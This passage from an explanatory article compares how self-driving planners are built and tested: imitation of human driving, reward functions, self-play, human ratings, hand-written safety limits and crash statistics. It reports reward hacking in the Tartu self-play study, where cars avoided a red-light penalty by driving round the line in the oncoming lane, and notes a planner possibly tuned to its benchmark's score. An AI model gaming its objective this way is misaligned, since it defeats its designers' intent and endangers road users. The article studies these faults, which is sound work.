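A multiplier of several hundred makes the network copy everything about those 20 recordings, including incidental details. If three of the drivers stopped to check their phones, the car may learn to sit at empty junctions. If most of the recordings come from one suburb, the car may stop properly there and roll through stop signs elsewhere.

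The multiplier can also change how the car behaves where there is no stop sign. Suppose engineers apply a multiplier of 50 to every recording in which a car stops. If 3 drivers in 100 stop at green lights for a reason the network can't detect, perhaps an approaching ambulance, they now count as 150 against the 97 who drove on. A network that picks the most common action will then stop at green lights. The engineers can avoid this by applying the multiplier only at stop signs, but then a person or a program has to find the stop signs in the recordings. The company also has to check that the car still sets off again after stopping at a sign.

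Deleting the recordings of the 980 drivers who rolled through also removes good driving, because many of them steered well, checked for pedestrians and took the corner at a sensible speed. The loss matters less with a large fleet, since 2% of a million approaches is still 20,000 full stops. However, if most drivers stop only when someone else is around, the remaining recordings will mainly show busy junctions. Empty junctions, where good examples would be most useful for training the network, will be the rarest case in the data.

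This can also keep the multiplier from working. Suppose that in all 20 full stops a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, and that the network can detect pedestrians. It can then fit every recording perfectly by stopping for pedestrians and rolling through otherwise. Counting each stop a million times would make no difference, because none of them shows a driver stopping at an empty junction.

Before deleting any recordings, engineers also have to define a full stop for the program that sorts them. If the program checks only whether the speed reached zero, it will keep a recording of a driver who stopped behind a queue and then rolled over the line. If it discards every recording in which the driver failed to stop, it will lose those in which a police officer waved the driver through, and the car may later stop in front of an officer who is telling it to go. Engineers face the same problems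 of definition and exceptions when they write rules for the car itself.

Engineers can also create the missing examples. A company could ask its own test drivers to stop fully at empty junctions, or have people label what the car should have done. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has people label virtual tests when human demonstrations are unavailable or not informative enough. Creating examples costs more than filtering, but it is the only one of these remedies that helps when no recorded driver behaved correctly.

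All these remedies require retraining, which can change other behaviour too. During Musk's live stream, the car tried to drive through a red light after detecting a green one meant for another lane, and Musk had to take over. According to Electrek, the other person in the car said this version had "a slight regression with traffic lights". Nobody has linked that fault to the stop-sign training, but it shows that some behaviour can get worse from one trained version to the next.

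### Common and incorrect, rare and correct

*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, treats the stop sign as an example of a general fault in imitation. It describes end-to-end training as maximising P(y | x), the probability of the path *y* that a human would take after the video *x*. This objective does not account for whether the path was right, so it favours what they call the "common & incorrect", such as a rolling stop, over the "rare & correct". Their other examples are reckless drivers and rude drivers who cut into a queue.

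More data of the same kind doesn't help. If the company in the example collects 2,000 approaches instead of 1,000, it will have about 1,960 rolls and 40 stops, and the average will still be 3.92 mph. Compounding error is different, because additional recordings can at least reduce it if they show recoveries.

In May 2026, Mobileye added a mathematical argument about situations that are themselves rare. If a situation makes up one in 100,000 training examples, the network will train on it about ten times in a million steps. Nearly all the other steps use common situations in which drivers' choices vary. Even if the network already has the right probabilities for those choices, each recording shifts it towards the one that a particular driver made. These random shifts can outweigh the effect of the ten useful examples.

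Tesla answers that a developer can choose its training data. Kothari reports Musk as saying that data quality is very important and that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, which concerns European rules, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". If the network trains mostly on full stops, the correct behaviour is also the common one in its data, and P(y | x) favours it.

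This is a good reply for stop signs. The objective only favours what is common in the training data, and the developer controls that data. A speed of zero is also easy to measure, so a program can find good examples automatically. Cutting in rudely is much harder to test for, because the same movement can be rude in one queue and expected in another. The reply also doesn't help with correct behaviour that the developer hasn't thought to look for.

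Selecting the training examples also supports part of Mobileye's argument, because somebody at Tesla had to decide that full stops are correct and arrange the training accordingly. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call this "glue code shifted to offline". Engineers still write down what they want, but in the software that prepares the data instead of the software that drives the car. Musk's claim that no line of code tells the car to stop can be true of the software in the car, but it leaves out this earlier work.

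Mobileye's compound system relies partly on RSS, whose following-distance rule doesn't prevent a car from rolling through an empty junction at 4 mph. Mobileye would still need a separate rule requiring a stop, so its executives overstate what RSS does at a stop sign when they say it "separates correct from incorrect". The company sells the kind of mixed system it recommends, which is a reason to check its argument but doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

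Elsewhere, Mobileye sets two requirements that help compare the methods. Engineers should be able to fix a repeatable mistake at once without making the rest of the driving worse, and a car's trade-off between safety and usefulness should be open enough for society to influence it through regulation. Tesla's written feature met the first requirement fairly well, and the second once Tesla had filed the conditions. With a trained planner, a regulator has to rely more on how the car behaves. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), for instance, is part of an inquiry into how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

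| | Written code | Training on examples |
|---|---|---|
| Where the requirement sits | In conditions that people can read, such as "below 5.6 mph" | In the choice of recordings, the training objective and the fitted network |
| How engineers change it | They edit the conditions or switch the feature off, then test | They add, remove or reweight recordings, retrain the network, then test |
| How far a change spreads | Mostly to stop signs, and to any other code that uses the same conditions | Possibly to any situation, including green lights; engineers have to test to find out |
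| How exceptions work | Someone writes each one, such as obeying an officer who waves the car through | The network can learn them if the recordings include enough cases and the filter keeps them |
| What an outsider can inspect | The car's behaviour, and the conditions if the company discloses them | The car's behaviour, and the data and selection rules if the company discloses them; the fitted numbers explain little |

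## Correcting imitation with scores, human judgements and fixed limits

Even a network trained on carefully selected recordings can drive badly in situations that the recordings hardly cover. Developers therefore often supplement imitation by training the network to raise a numerical score, training it on people's ratings of alternative paths, or adding hand-written limits that reject unsafe plans. Someone has to write the score, instruct the raters or set the limits, so these methods bring back decisions that copying people seemed to make unnecessary.

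### Training by score

In reinforcement learning, a network learns to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator because the errors include crashes. A reward function scores what happens at each moment, and a program adds up the scores over the drive. The network tries different actions in similar situations, and training makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser call this an outcome-based method and imitation a behaviour-based one. The developer specifies the result through the reward function and accepts whatever driving achieves it.

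Because the network drives during training, it gets practice at recovering from its own errors. It also loses points for relying on the wrong cue. For example, the network described earlier, which brakes only when a dashboard light is on, would lose points for hitting a simulated pedestrian.

Suppose engineers score each hour of driving with this function (the numbers are invented):

score = kilometres travelled − 0.5 × hard brakes − C × collisions

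The three terms stand for progress, comfort and safety, and C is the penalty for a collision. The engineers use the function to compare two planners:

| | Careful planner | Hurried planner |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in an hour | 30 km | 34 km |
| Hard brakes in an hour | 2 | 4 |
| Collisions | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Average score if C = 100 | 29.0 | 31.9 |
| Average score if C = 10,000 | 28.9 | 22.0 |

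With a collision penalty C of 100, the hurried planner scores higher than the careful one even though it crashes 100 times as often. Each hour, it gains four points from the extra distance and loses one through extra braking. One collision cancels 100 km of progress, but the hurried planner crashes only once in 1,000 hours, so the penalty averages 0.1 points an hour. The careful planner scores higher only if C is above about 3,030.

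The comfort term affects safety too. Braking hard lowers the score by half a point, so if the collision penalty C is 100, it improves the expected score only when it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 200. If C is 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 20,000. Engineers who add a comfort term are therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much danger justifies a hard stop.

If the penalty C is above 2.9 million, however, even the careful planner averages less than zero, so a car that stays parked gets the best score.

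### Faults in published reward functions

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 research papers on driving. Failing any of the first four means the function has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| What to look for | Example in driving |
|---|---|
| Points for a way of driving instead of a result | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian |
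| A preference that people would reject | A crash halfway scores better than staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | The function approves of a car that crashes every few kilometres |
| Loopholes | The car drives in circles and collects the same progress points repeatedly |
| Missing outcomes | With no comfort term, the car may accelerate and brake violently |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both cover damage to the car |
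| Tuning by trial and error | Engineers adjust the function until one network drives well, then use it elsewhere |
| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out when a run ends or how long each time step lasts |

The check for risk tolerance compares a gamble with a certainty. The car can stay parked, or it can set off and either arrive or crash halfway. Let p be the chance of arriving at which the function is indifferent between setting off and staying parked:

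G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Here G is the total score. With the function above, leaving out hard brakes, a 10 km trip earns 10 points if the car arrives, 5 − C if it crashes halfway, and 0 if it stays parked. If C is 4, the crashed trip earns one point, so a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. If C is 100, p is about 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Any car that averages more than 100 km between crashes therefore scores higher than a parked one.

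Knox and colleagues could make these calculations for nine of the published functions. Seven scored the crash halfway above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have rated as acceptable a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would.

That estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions was written for a racing video game. The papers were also academic, so the results don't show what commercial developers use. But a faulty function is easy to overlook, because its designers usually judge the trained car by other measures. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the function until the car drove acceptably.

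Some researchers might defend a low collision penalty as a training aid. A network crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty for each crash is high, it may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

### Adding a score to imitation

Waymo researchers tested a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning on a large scale in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a network to maximise

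expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the human's action

The second part is the imitation objective described earlier, weighted by λ. The researchers expected imitation to teach ordinary driving and the reward to matter most in rare situations with few demonstrations, which let them keep the reward simple. It had separate penalties for coming within one metre of another vehicle or of the road edge, and both grew as the distance shrank.

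They compared four planners in simulation, all trained on the most difficult tenth of the segments. A run counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road:

| Planner | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
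| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation planners. Over all segments, it did no better than that planner and covered about a tenth less distance. A small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without making the car much less safe, but a large one made it worse. The planner trained only on the reward swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed down inside a junction and another car hit it from behind.

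The simulator replayed the other vehicles from recordings, so they couldn't react. Lu and colleagues classified 40 of the combined planner's failures. In 15 of them, a replayed vehicle drove into the car, and many of these collisions might not happen on a real road. Another seven failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly. None of the failures they classified for the better imitation planner had these causes. The reward contained nothing about traffic rules, so the combined planner could learn them only from the imitation half of its training.

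### Self-play

Reinforcement learning can also work without demonstrations. In self-play, copies of one network control all the road users in a simulator and learn by driving among each other. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a network this way at Apple (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It drove 1.6 billion simulated km, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

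The simulator held 38,400 separate worlds with up to 150 road users in each. Each road user earned points for reaching a series of points on a map and lost points for faults including collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. The researchers set the weight of each reward and penalty at random for each road user, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The researchers also made some road users temporarily blind to other vehicles and made others brake for no reason, so that the network would learn to cope with bad driving.

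Each copy received its own weights as an input, so the researchers could choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network. Somebody still has to decide what counts as good driving, but can do so after the network is trained.

Although it had trained on no human driving, the network beat the previous best results on three public driving benchmarks, two of which use recorded real-world traffic. In long simulated runs, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the figures are hardly comparable. The simulated car drove among copies of itself that the researchers had set to prioritise safety, and it didn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet make claims about real roads.

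The reward, which the researchers call minimal, had nine parts, and they had to design the simulated world around it. For example, they kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less. The training method gives more weight to earlier points than to later ones, so a car could have scored higher by running a long red light, despite the penalty. They report that the trained cars also waited at the longer red lights that sometimes appeared in the benchmarks.

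Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system similar to Apple's for the Estonian city of Tartu. On one set of simulated routes, their networks scored about 30 out of 100, while Apple's scored 93. Their networks were a tenth the size and trained on far less driving, so the gap is weak evidence against the original study, and the individual mistakes are more informative.

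The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction. The reward function penalised the car for crossing the line, but the line didn't extend across the oncoming lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had avoided the penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane. Most of the others happened because the test simulator used a different definition of running a red light. Driving round the line is an example of what engineers call reward hacking. Knox and colleagues think the term wrongly implies that the network is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a faulty function.

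The cars also ran stop signs. The researchers had set no penalty for this because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. They watched 117 of the violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction or none that the car needed to respond to, and 14% created a dangerous situation. The cars generally did stop when another vehicle was approaching. A network trained without any human driving had learned something close to the human rolling stop, which saves time and, under this reward function, carries no penalty at an empty junction.

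In other respects, self-play may produce driving that people find strange. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a network trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. If every copy learns that the car on the narrower road goes first, the copies will rarely collide, but a human who expects the opposite might hit one of them. A reward function without terms for local customs won't correct this.

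*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of recorded driving. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier method of this kind for tying the network to recorded behaviour and limiting what self-play can discover. Other papers make the simulations more realistic. In Apple's simulator, pedestrians moved like very small cars, whereas *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving and their own rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replaces the simplified map data with camera-like images.

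### Training on people's ratings

A rude merge is hard to define in a reward function, but most people can recognise one. Engineers can therefore ask people to judge different paths through the same situation and use the answers for training.

If people compare two paths at a time, engineers can give each path a score r and adjust the scores until they predict the answers. A common formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

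If two paths have equal scores, people are expected to split evenly over which is better, and a larger gap in scores predicts more agreement. Engineers fit a network to many of these comparisons so that it can score new paths, then train the planner to produce paths that score higher.

The gap reflects how many people agreed, which can differ from how much the choice matters. In the Motional study described earlier, the 29-to-5 vote for hitting a vehicle instead of a pedestrian gives a gap of about 1.8. The 14-to-0 vote against passing too close to another vehicle gives no finite gap, because a larger gap always fits the vote better. Fitting scores to each pair separately would therefore penalize the close pass more, relative to its alternative, than hitting the pedestrian.

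*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings instead of comparisons. Its 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, come from Waymo's driving logs and show situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter rider falling over. A rater finds the moment in each clip when the car has to make a decision. An existing model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Raters then choose three to score, at least one of which has to be good.

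Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more if a path has several faults.

These deductions require most of the same choices as a reward function. If raters apply them literally, an unsafe path with no other fault gets 8, the same as a safe path that brakes too much and wastes time. Any score of 6 or more counts as safe and feasible. A path that ends in a collision would probably have several faults and lose more, but that depends on the rater's discretion.

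For the taxi behind the delivery lorry, crossing the double line loses two points because it is illegal, while waiting loses one because it is inefficient. A rater who followed the instructions literally would prefer waiting, but Waymo's own cars no longer wait in this situation.

Developers can turn these ratings into a reward. A network's path gets the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it, and the score falls quickly beyond that. At 40 km/h or more, a path still counts as close enough if it is a metre to one side after three seconds. A network could therefore pass a cyclist almost a metre closer than the rated path without losing any of the score. The lowest possible score is 4, so a poor path and a disastrous one can also get the same reward.

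Poutine, a model trained with this reward, scored 7.99 on Waymo's test. AutoVLA, a similar model whose reward measured only how closely its path matched the recorded one, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of reward, but the two models also differed in their training data and in how they reasoned about a scene. A third model, HMVLM, used no reinforcement learning and still outscored AutoVLA, with 7.74. Poutine also had the advantage of being trained on the measure used in the test.

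### Whose judgement the network learns

The raters for Waymo's dataset are trained workers who follow the company's instructions. A network trained on their scores learns Waymo's deductions, with some individual judgement where the instructions allow it. It doesn't learn what passengers want, or what a cyclist thinks of a car that passes closely. A company could ask cyclists to rate the same clips, but it would then have to decide how much their answers count when passengers disagree.

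Raters can also judge only the paths they are shown. If the model that generates the paths never produces one that slows down early, raters can't reward that choice. Waymo's raters choose three paths from a varied set, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Hindsight may also affect the scores. The rating software lets people move forward in time and compare each path with what the other road users did next. If a pedestrian at the kerb stayed there, a path that passed at full speed looks efficient and one that slowed down looks too cautious, although the driver couldn't have known the pedestrian would stay. Mobileye makes a similar point about judging driving after an accident, when people know the outcome.

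### Fixed limits around a learned planner

Scores and ratings influence what a network usually does, but they can't guarantee what it will do next. Some developers therefore add a layer of hand-written code between the network and the controls. The network proposes a path, and the layer calculates whether the path breaks a limit. If it does, the layer chooses another path or brakes.

In Mobileye's system, the limits come from RSS, the set of safe-distance rules described earlier. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the braking assumptions might require a 22-metre gap. If the network proposes a lane change that would leave 15 metres to the car in front, the layer rejects it, regardless of why the network proposed it or how often people in the recordings did the same.

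Mobileye separates perception errors from planning errors. People can agree on whether the system missed a car, so the company counts such errors and tries to make them rare. For planning, where people often disagree about whether a car should have yielded, the company sets limits in advance instead of predicting what others will do. It aims for a planner that never causes an accident.

That goal depends on how the company defines "cause". Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could appear at any moment. A car that allowed for this would have to crawl, blocking the street. RSS therefore makes assumptions about how other people can reasonably be expected to move. If the child rides faster than assumed, the car could hit the child without breaking a limit. The company therefore guarantees only that the car keeps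 to these assumptions, and people could still get hurt.

A distance limit also permits much bad driving. The assumptions that require 22 metres at higher speed require only 1.75 metres in a queue moving at 2 m/s. A car could push into a small gap near the front of the queue without breaking the limit, though everyone behind would find this rude. The car could also make a prohibited U-turn on an empty road.

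Waymo's layer, which also checks traffic law, could reject the U-turn if the system had detected the sign. But checks based on the law need exceptions. A layer that never let the car cross a double line would trap the taxi behind the lorry, so Waymo presumably allows for such cases somewhere in its software. Courtesy is harder to check, for the same reason it is hard to include in a reward function.

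Nvidia's design for Mercedes-Benz falls back on a rule-based program when confidence in the learned network drops. This should help in strange situations where the network's output is uncertain. It may not help when the network gives a wrong output with high confidence, as the one that relied on the dashboard light would.

Like the planner, such a layer can't allow for a cyclist that the system hasn't detected. Mobileye tries to reduce this risk by running one perception system on cameras and another on lidar and radar. If each missed an important object once in 10,000 cases, and the misses were unrelated, both would miss it once in 100 million. The benefit is smaller if conditions such as heavy snow affect both systems.

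Overrides can be dangerous too. If the layer brakes hard whenever another driver cuts in, the car behind may hit it. Engineers can loosen the limits to avoid this, but then the layer catches fewer unsafe plans.

### Why Tesla and Wayve rely less on written limits

According to Understanding AI, Tesla and Wayve believe that a single learned system will win because of the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that the best results in AI often come from training simple designs at a larger scale. On this view, a hand-written limit, such as the rule that would send a car through Elluswamy's puddle, may help today but hold back a better network later.

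A layer can check a gap only if some part of the system outputs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A network that goes straight from camera images to steering commands doesn't need to produce these numbers, so its developers would have to add a part that does.

Wayve has tried to train caution into the network instead. In 2024 it described using simulation to give its models an "innate safety reflex". A trained reflex could respond to dangers that no engineer had listed, but it isn't guaranteed to work, and the company can only discover its failures through testing.

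Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network is an easy way to start but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo holds this view partly because a company has to prove its system is safe as well as make it safe. If engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the perception module found them all without also judging the driving. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the separate parts in their systems because investors like the idea of a single network. It expects that Wayve will need more parts that engineers can test separately as the company prepares its system for sale.

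## Measuring whether the system drives well

Judging how well a car drives is harder than checking which objects it detected. A tester can compare the car's path with a human's, let the car drive in a simulator, compare its reactions with those of an imaginary good driver, or count its crashes. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Testing without written requirements

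Testers normally check software against written requirements. If a warning light must come on when brake pressure falls below a certain value, the tester lowers the pressure and watches the light. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* explains that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, ties each type of test to a design or requirement document.

Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author of that paper, argues that machine learning breaks this link. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* quotes him as saying "you don't know how to write the requirements". Koopman and Wagner describe the requirements as implicit in the training data in their slides on the same subject.

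Koopman gives the example of a company that teaches a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network may learn to recognise orange shirts instead of arms and legs. If the test recordings also show people in orange shirts, the network will pass but may then miss a pedestrian in a grey coat.

This argument is stronger for perception than for planning. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but an engineer can easily write "come to a complete stop before the line" and test any car against it, including one with a learned planner. The motorway formulas described earlier work the same way. However, a complete set of requirements for good driving would be the same endless list of cases that led engineers to use learning. A network that stops correctly at 500 junctions may also fail at the next one because of a detail nobody thought to vary, so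 the tester needs a reason to believe the tested junctions represent the others.

Koopman wanted companies to give such reasons to an independent agency because, he told IEEE Spectrum, he was "not so keen to take their word for it." The companies would have to include evidence that their training and test data represent the conditions the car will meet.

### Safety cases and standards

A safety case, the structured argument mentioned earlier, is the usual way to give those reasons. Its main claim might be that a driverless taxi is safe enough to operate in Phoenix. Smaller claims support it, for example that the taxi detects pedestrians who step out between parked cars and brakes for them in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as track tests, and a list of assumptions, such as dry roads. A reviewer can then object to a particular claim, test or assumption.

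Three standards deal with different parts of the problem:

- **UL 4600** requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case and lists the subjects it has to cover. It sets no pass mark for driving. Koopman led the drafting.
- **ISO 21448** covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't pick out a pedestrian against low sun. Developers have to look for situations that make the system unsafe, including ones they didn't know about.
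- **ISO/PAS 8800** applies to AI in road vehicles. It extends safety work to the data and the training process, so a developer may need to set requirements for the recordings even if it can't write them for the network.

ISO/PAS 8800 could require the pedestrian recordings to include a range of clothing. This answers part of Koopman's objection, but somebody still has to realise that clothing matters.

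Developers also need to check a safety case after the cars are on the road. They can attach a measurable limit to a claim and monitor the fleet against it. Suppose the case allows for one failure of a certain kind in 100 million miles. Koopman's blog on autonomous vehicle safety explains that a single failure doesn't necessarily disprove the claim, since it may be the one allowed for. Engineers have to look at the fleet's history to see whether such failures are happening too often.

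The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and chooses most of the evidence. An orderly argument can still leave out a danger, such as a pedestrian trapped under the car after a collision. None of the three standards specifies how long a taxi should wait behind a delivery lorry. The developer has to decide that and then find a way to measure whether the car carries out the decision well.

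### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a planner is to run it on recorded traffic and compare its plan with what the human driver did. This is an open-loop test, because the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it has to handle next.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The comparison used 1,118 situations, each 15 seconds long. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping clear of collisions. Causing a crash or leaving the road usually reduces it to zero.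 In the closed-loop tests, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the simulated car.

One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following traffic that dates from 2000. It sets the car's acceleration with a single formula:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle in front, and s\* is the safety margin. The exponent δ controls how early the car eases off as it nears its target speed. For example, if a is 1 m/s², v₀ is 15 m/s, s\* is 15 metres and δ is 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 metres accelerates gently, at 0.24 m/s². With a gap of 10 metres, it brakes at 1.45 m/s².

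The researchers also built several planners of their own, whose names begin with PDM. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned, no information about other road users) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
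| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a learned addition) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open received only the route ahead and the car's own recent motion, so it would have hit any pedestrian in its path. It still had the best open-loop score of any planner, because people mostly follow their lane at a steady speed and it could match the human's path closely with those inputs alone.

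IDM's poor score in the open-loop test had little to do with safety. In one situation, it took a different lane from the human and followed it without trouble. PDM-Open took the human's lane, but its small errors built up until it left the road. When the researchers cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54.

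PDM-Hybrid is the best evidence against relying on open-loop scores. The car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. PDM-Hybrid leaves those two seconds unchanged and uses a learned network to make the rest of the plan look more human. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

These results are weaker evidence about whether rules are better than learning. PDM-Closed considers 15 possible paths, which combine five speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each for four seconds and takes the one with the highest score. Its scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's, so some of its success may come from optimizing for the benchmark's score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, points out that IDM may also have had an advantage when the other vehicles reacted to it, because they follow a similar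 formula. But IDM did about as well when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so this can't explain much of its score.

The planners also received perfect information about nearby objects. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, which avoids a risky manoeuvre in a 15-second test but would leave a taxi stuck behind a parked lorry.

Learned planners have improved since 2023. Apple's self-play network, for example, beat the earlier best result on nuPlan. But open-loop and closed-loop results can still diverge, as they did in Nvidia's 2025 study of training data. Some newer open-loop tests, such as Waymo's set of rare situations, give credit for several good paths instead of only the human driver's. That is fairer to a planner that chooses another reasonable lane, but these tests still don't require the car to recover from its own errors.

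The results of closed-loop tests depend on the simulator. Dauner and colleagues found that recorded traffic makes a simulation too aggressive because the other vehicles do not react to the car. They also found that the reactive traffic they used was unrealistically passive. A planner that forces its way into gaps could do well among passive drivers and cause crashes on a real street.

### Reference driver models

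A simulator can show that a car hit something, but some crashes are unavoidable. To check whether a crash was avoidable, testers can put a reference driver model, which simulates a competent human, in the same situation. If the model avoids the crash, the automated car should have avoided it too.

UN Regulation 157 uses this method for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the person at the wheel looks away. The regulation dates from 2021 and now covers speeds up to 130 km/h. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the regulation includes two models of a competent and careful driver. One, from Japan, waits for a fixed reaction time after detecting a danger and then brakes hard. The other uses fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees of danger, so it can start braking gently before the situation becomes critical.

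The chosen reaction time determines which crashes count as unavoidable. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of the car while travelling 10 m/s slower. A driver who reacts after 1.2 seconds loses 12 metres of the gap before braking and another 6.7 metres while braking at 7.5 m/s², so the driver needs a gap of about 19 metres to avoid a crash. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, about 14 metres is enough. If an automated car crashes after a cut-in at 16 metres, the crash therefore counts as unavoidable under the 1.2-second assumption but as a failure under the 0.7-second one.

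Olleja and colleagues compared the two driver models in the UN regulation with real drivers. They found that one model reacts later than the drivers and the other earlier, so the two can give different results for the same crash. A model that reacts late makes the test too easy, because a car can pass despite crashing where ordinary drivers would not. One that reacts early sets a stricter standard, but a car designed to match it may brake for vehicles that pose no danger.

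The test situations are also simplified. The regulation covers three types and describes each with a few numbers, such as the other vehicle's speed and distance. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticizes the regulation for assuming particular descriptions without further consideration. A real driver may drift towards the line, hesitate and then cut in suddenly, which is hard to capture with a single sideways speed.

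Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict") represents a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger. Waymo has used it to judge how well its software avoids collisions. The model sets a demanding standard for reactions because no human driver is in that state all the time.

However, NIEON describes a driver's response to a danger, so it doesn't test whether the driver should have slowed down earlier. A careful driver may slow down when they see parked cars outside a school, before any child appears. If the test starts when a child runs into the road, the model starts at the speed the automated car was already going.

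### How many miles are enough

Crash statistics avoid the problems of simulation because they come from real roads. But serious crashes are rare, so it takes many miles of driving to learn much from them.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

P(none) = e^(−rn)

In 2013, the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, the probability of such a clean record at that rate has to be 5% or less:

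n = −ln 0.05 / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

In other words, a fleet that was only as safe as the average driver would have at most a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatal crash. If a fatal crash does happen, the fleet needs more miles to support the same conclusion:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
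| 2 | 578 million |

Koopman objects that such figures rest on unrealistic assumptions because companies keep changing the software. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he says a company could have just been lucky for 300 million miles, and that yesterday's update could have made its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver. Miles driven before that update would not measure its effect on safety.

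Companies can get an answer sooner by counting less serious crashes, which happen more often. In the cities where Waymo operates, the human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles. A fleet would need to drive only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that benchmark. A low rate of serious injuries suggests a low rate of deaths but doesn't prove it, since a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still handle a few very dangerous situations badly.

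### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, regardless of who was at fault:

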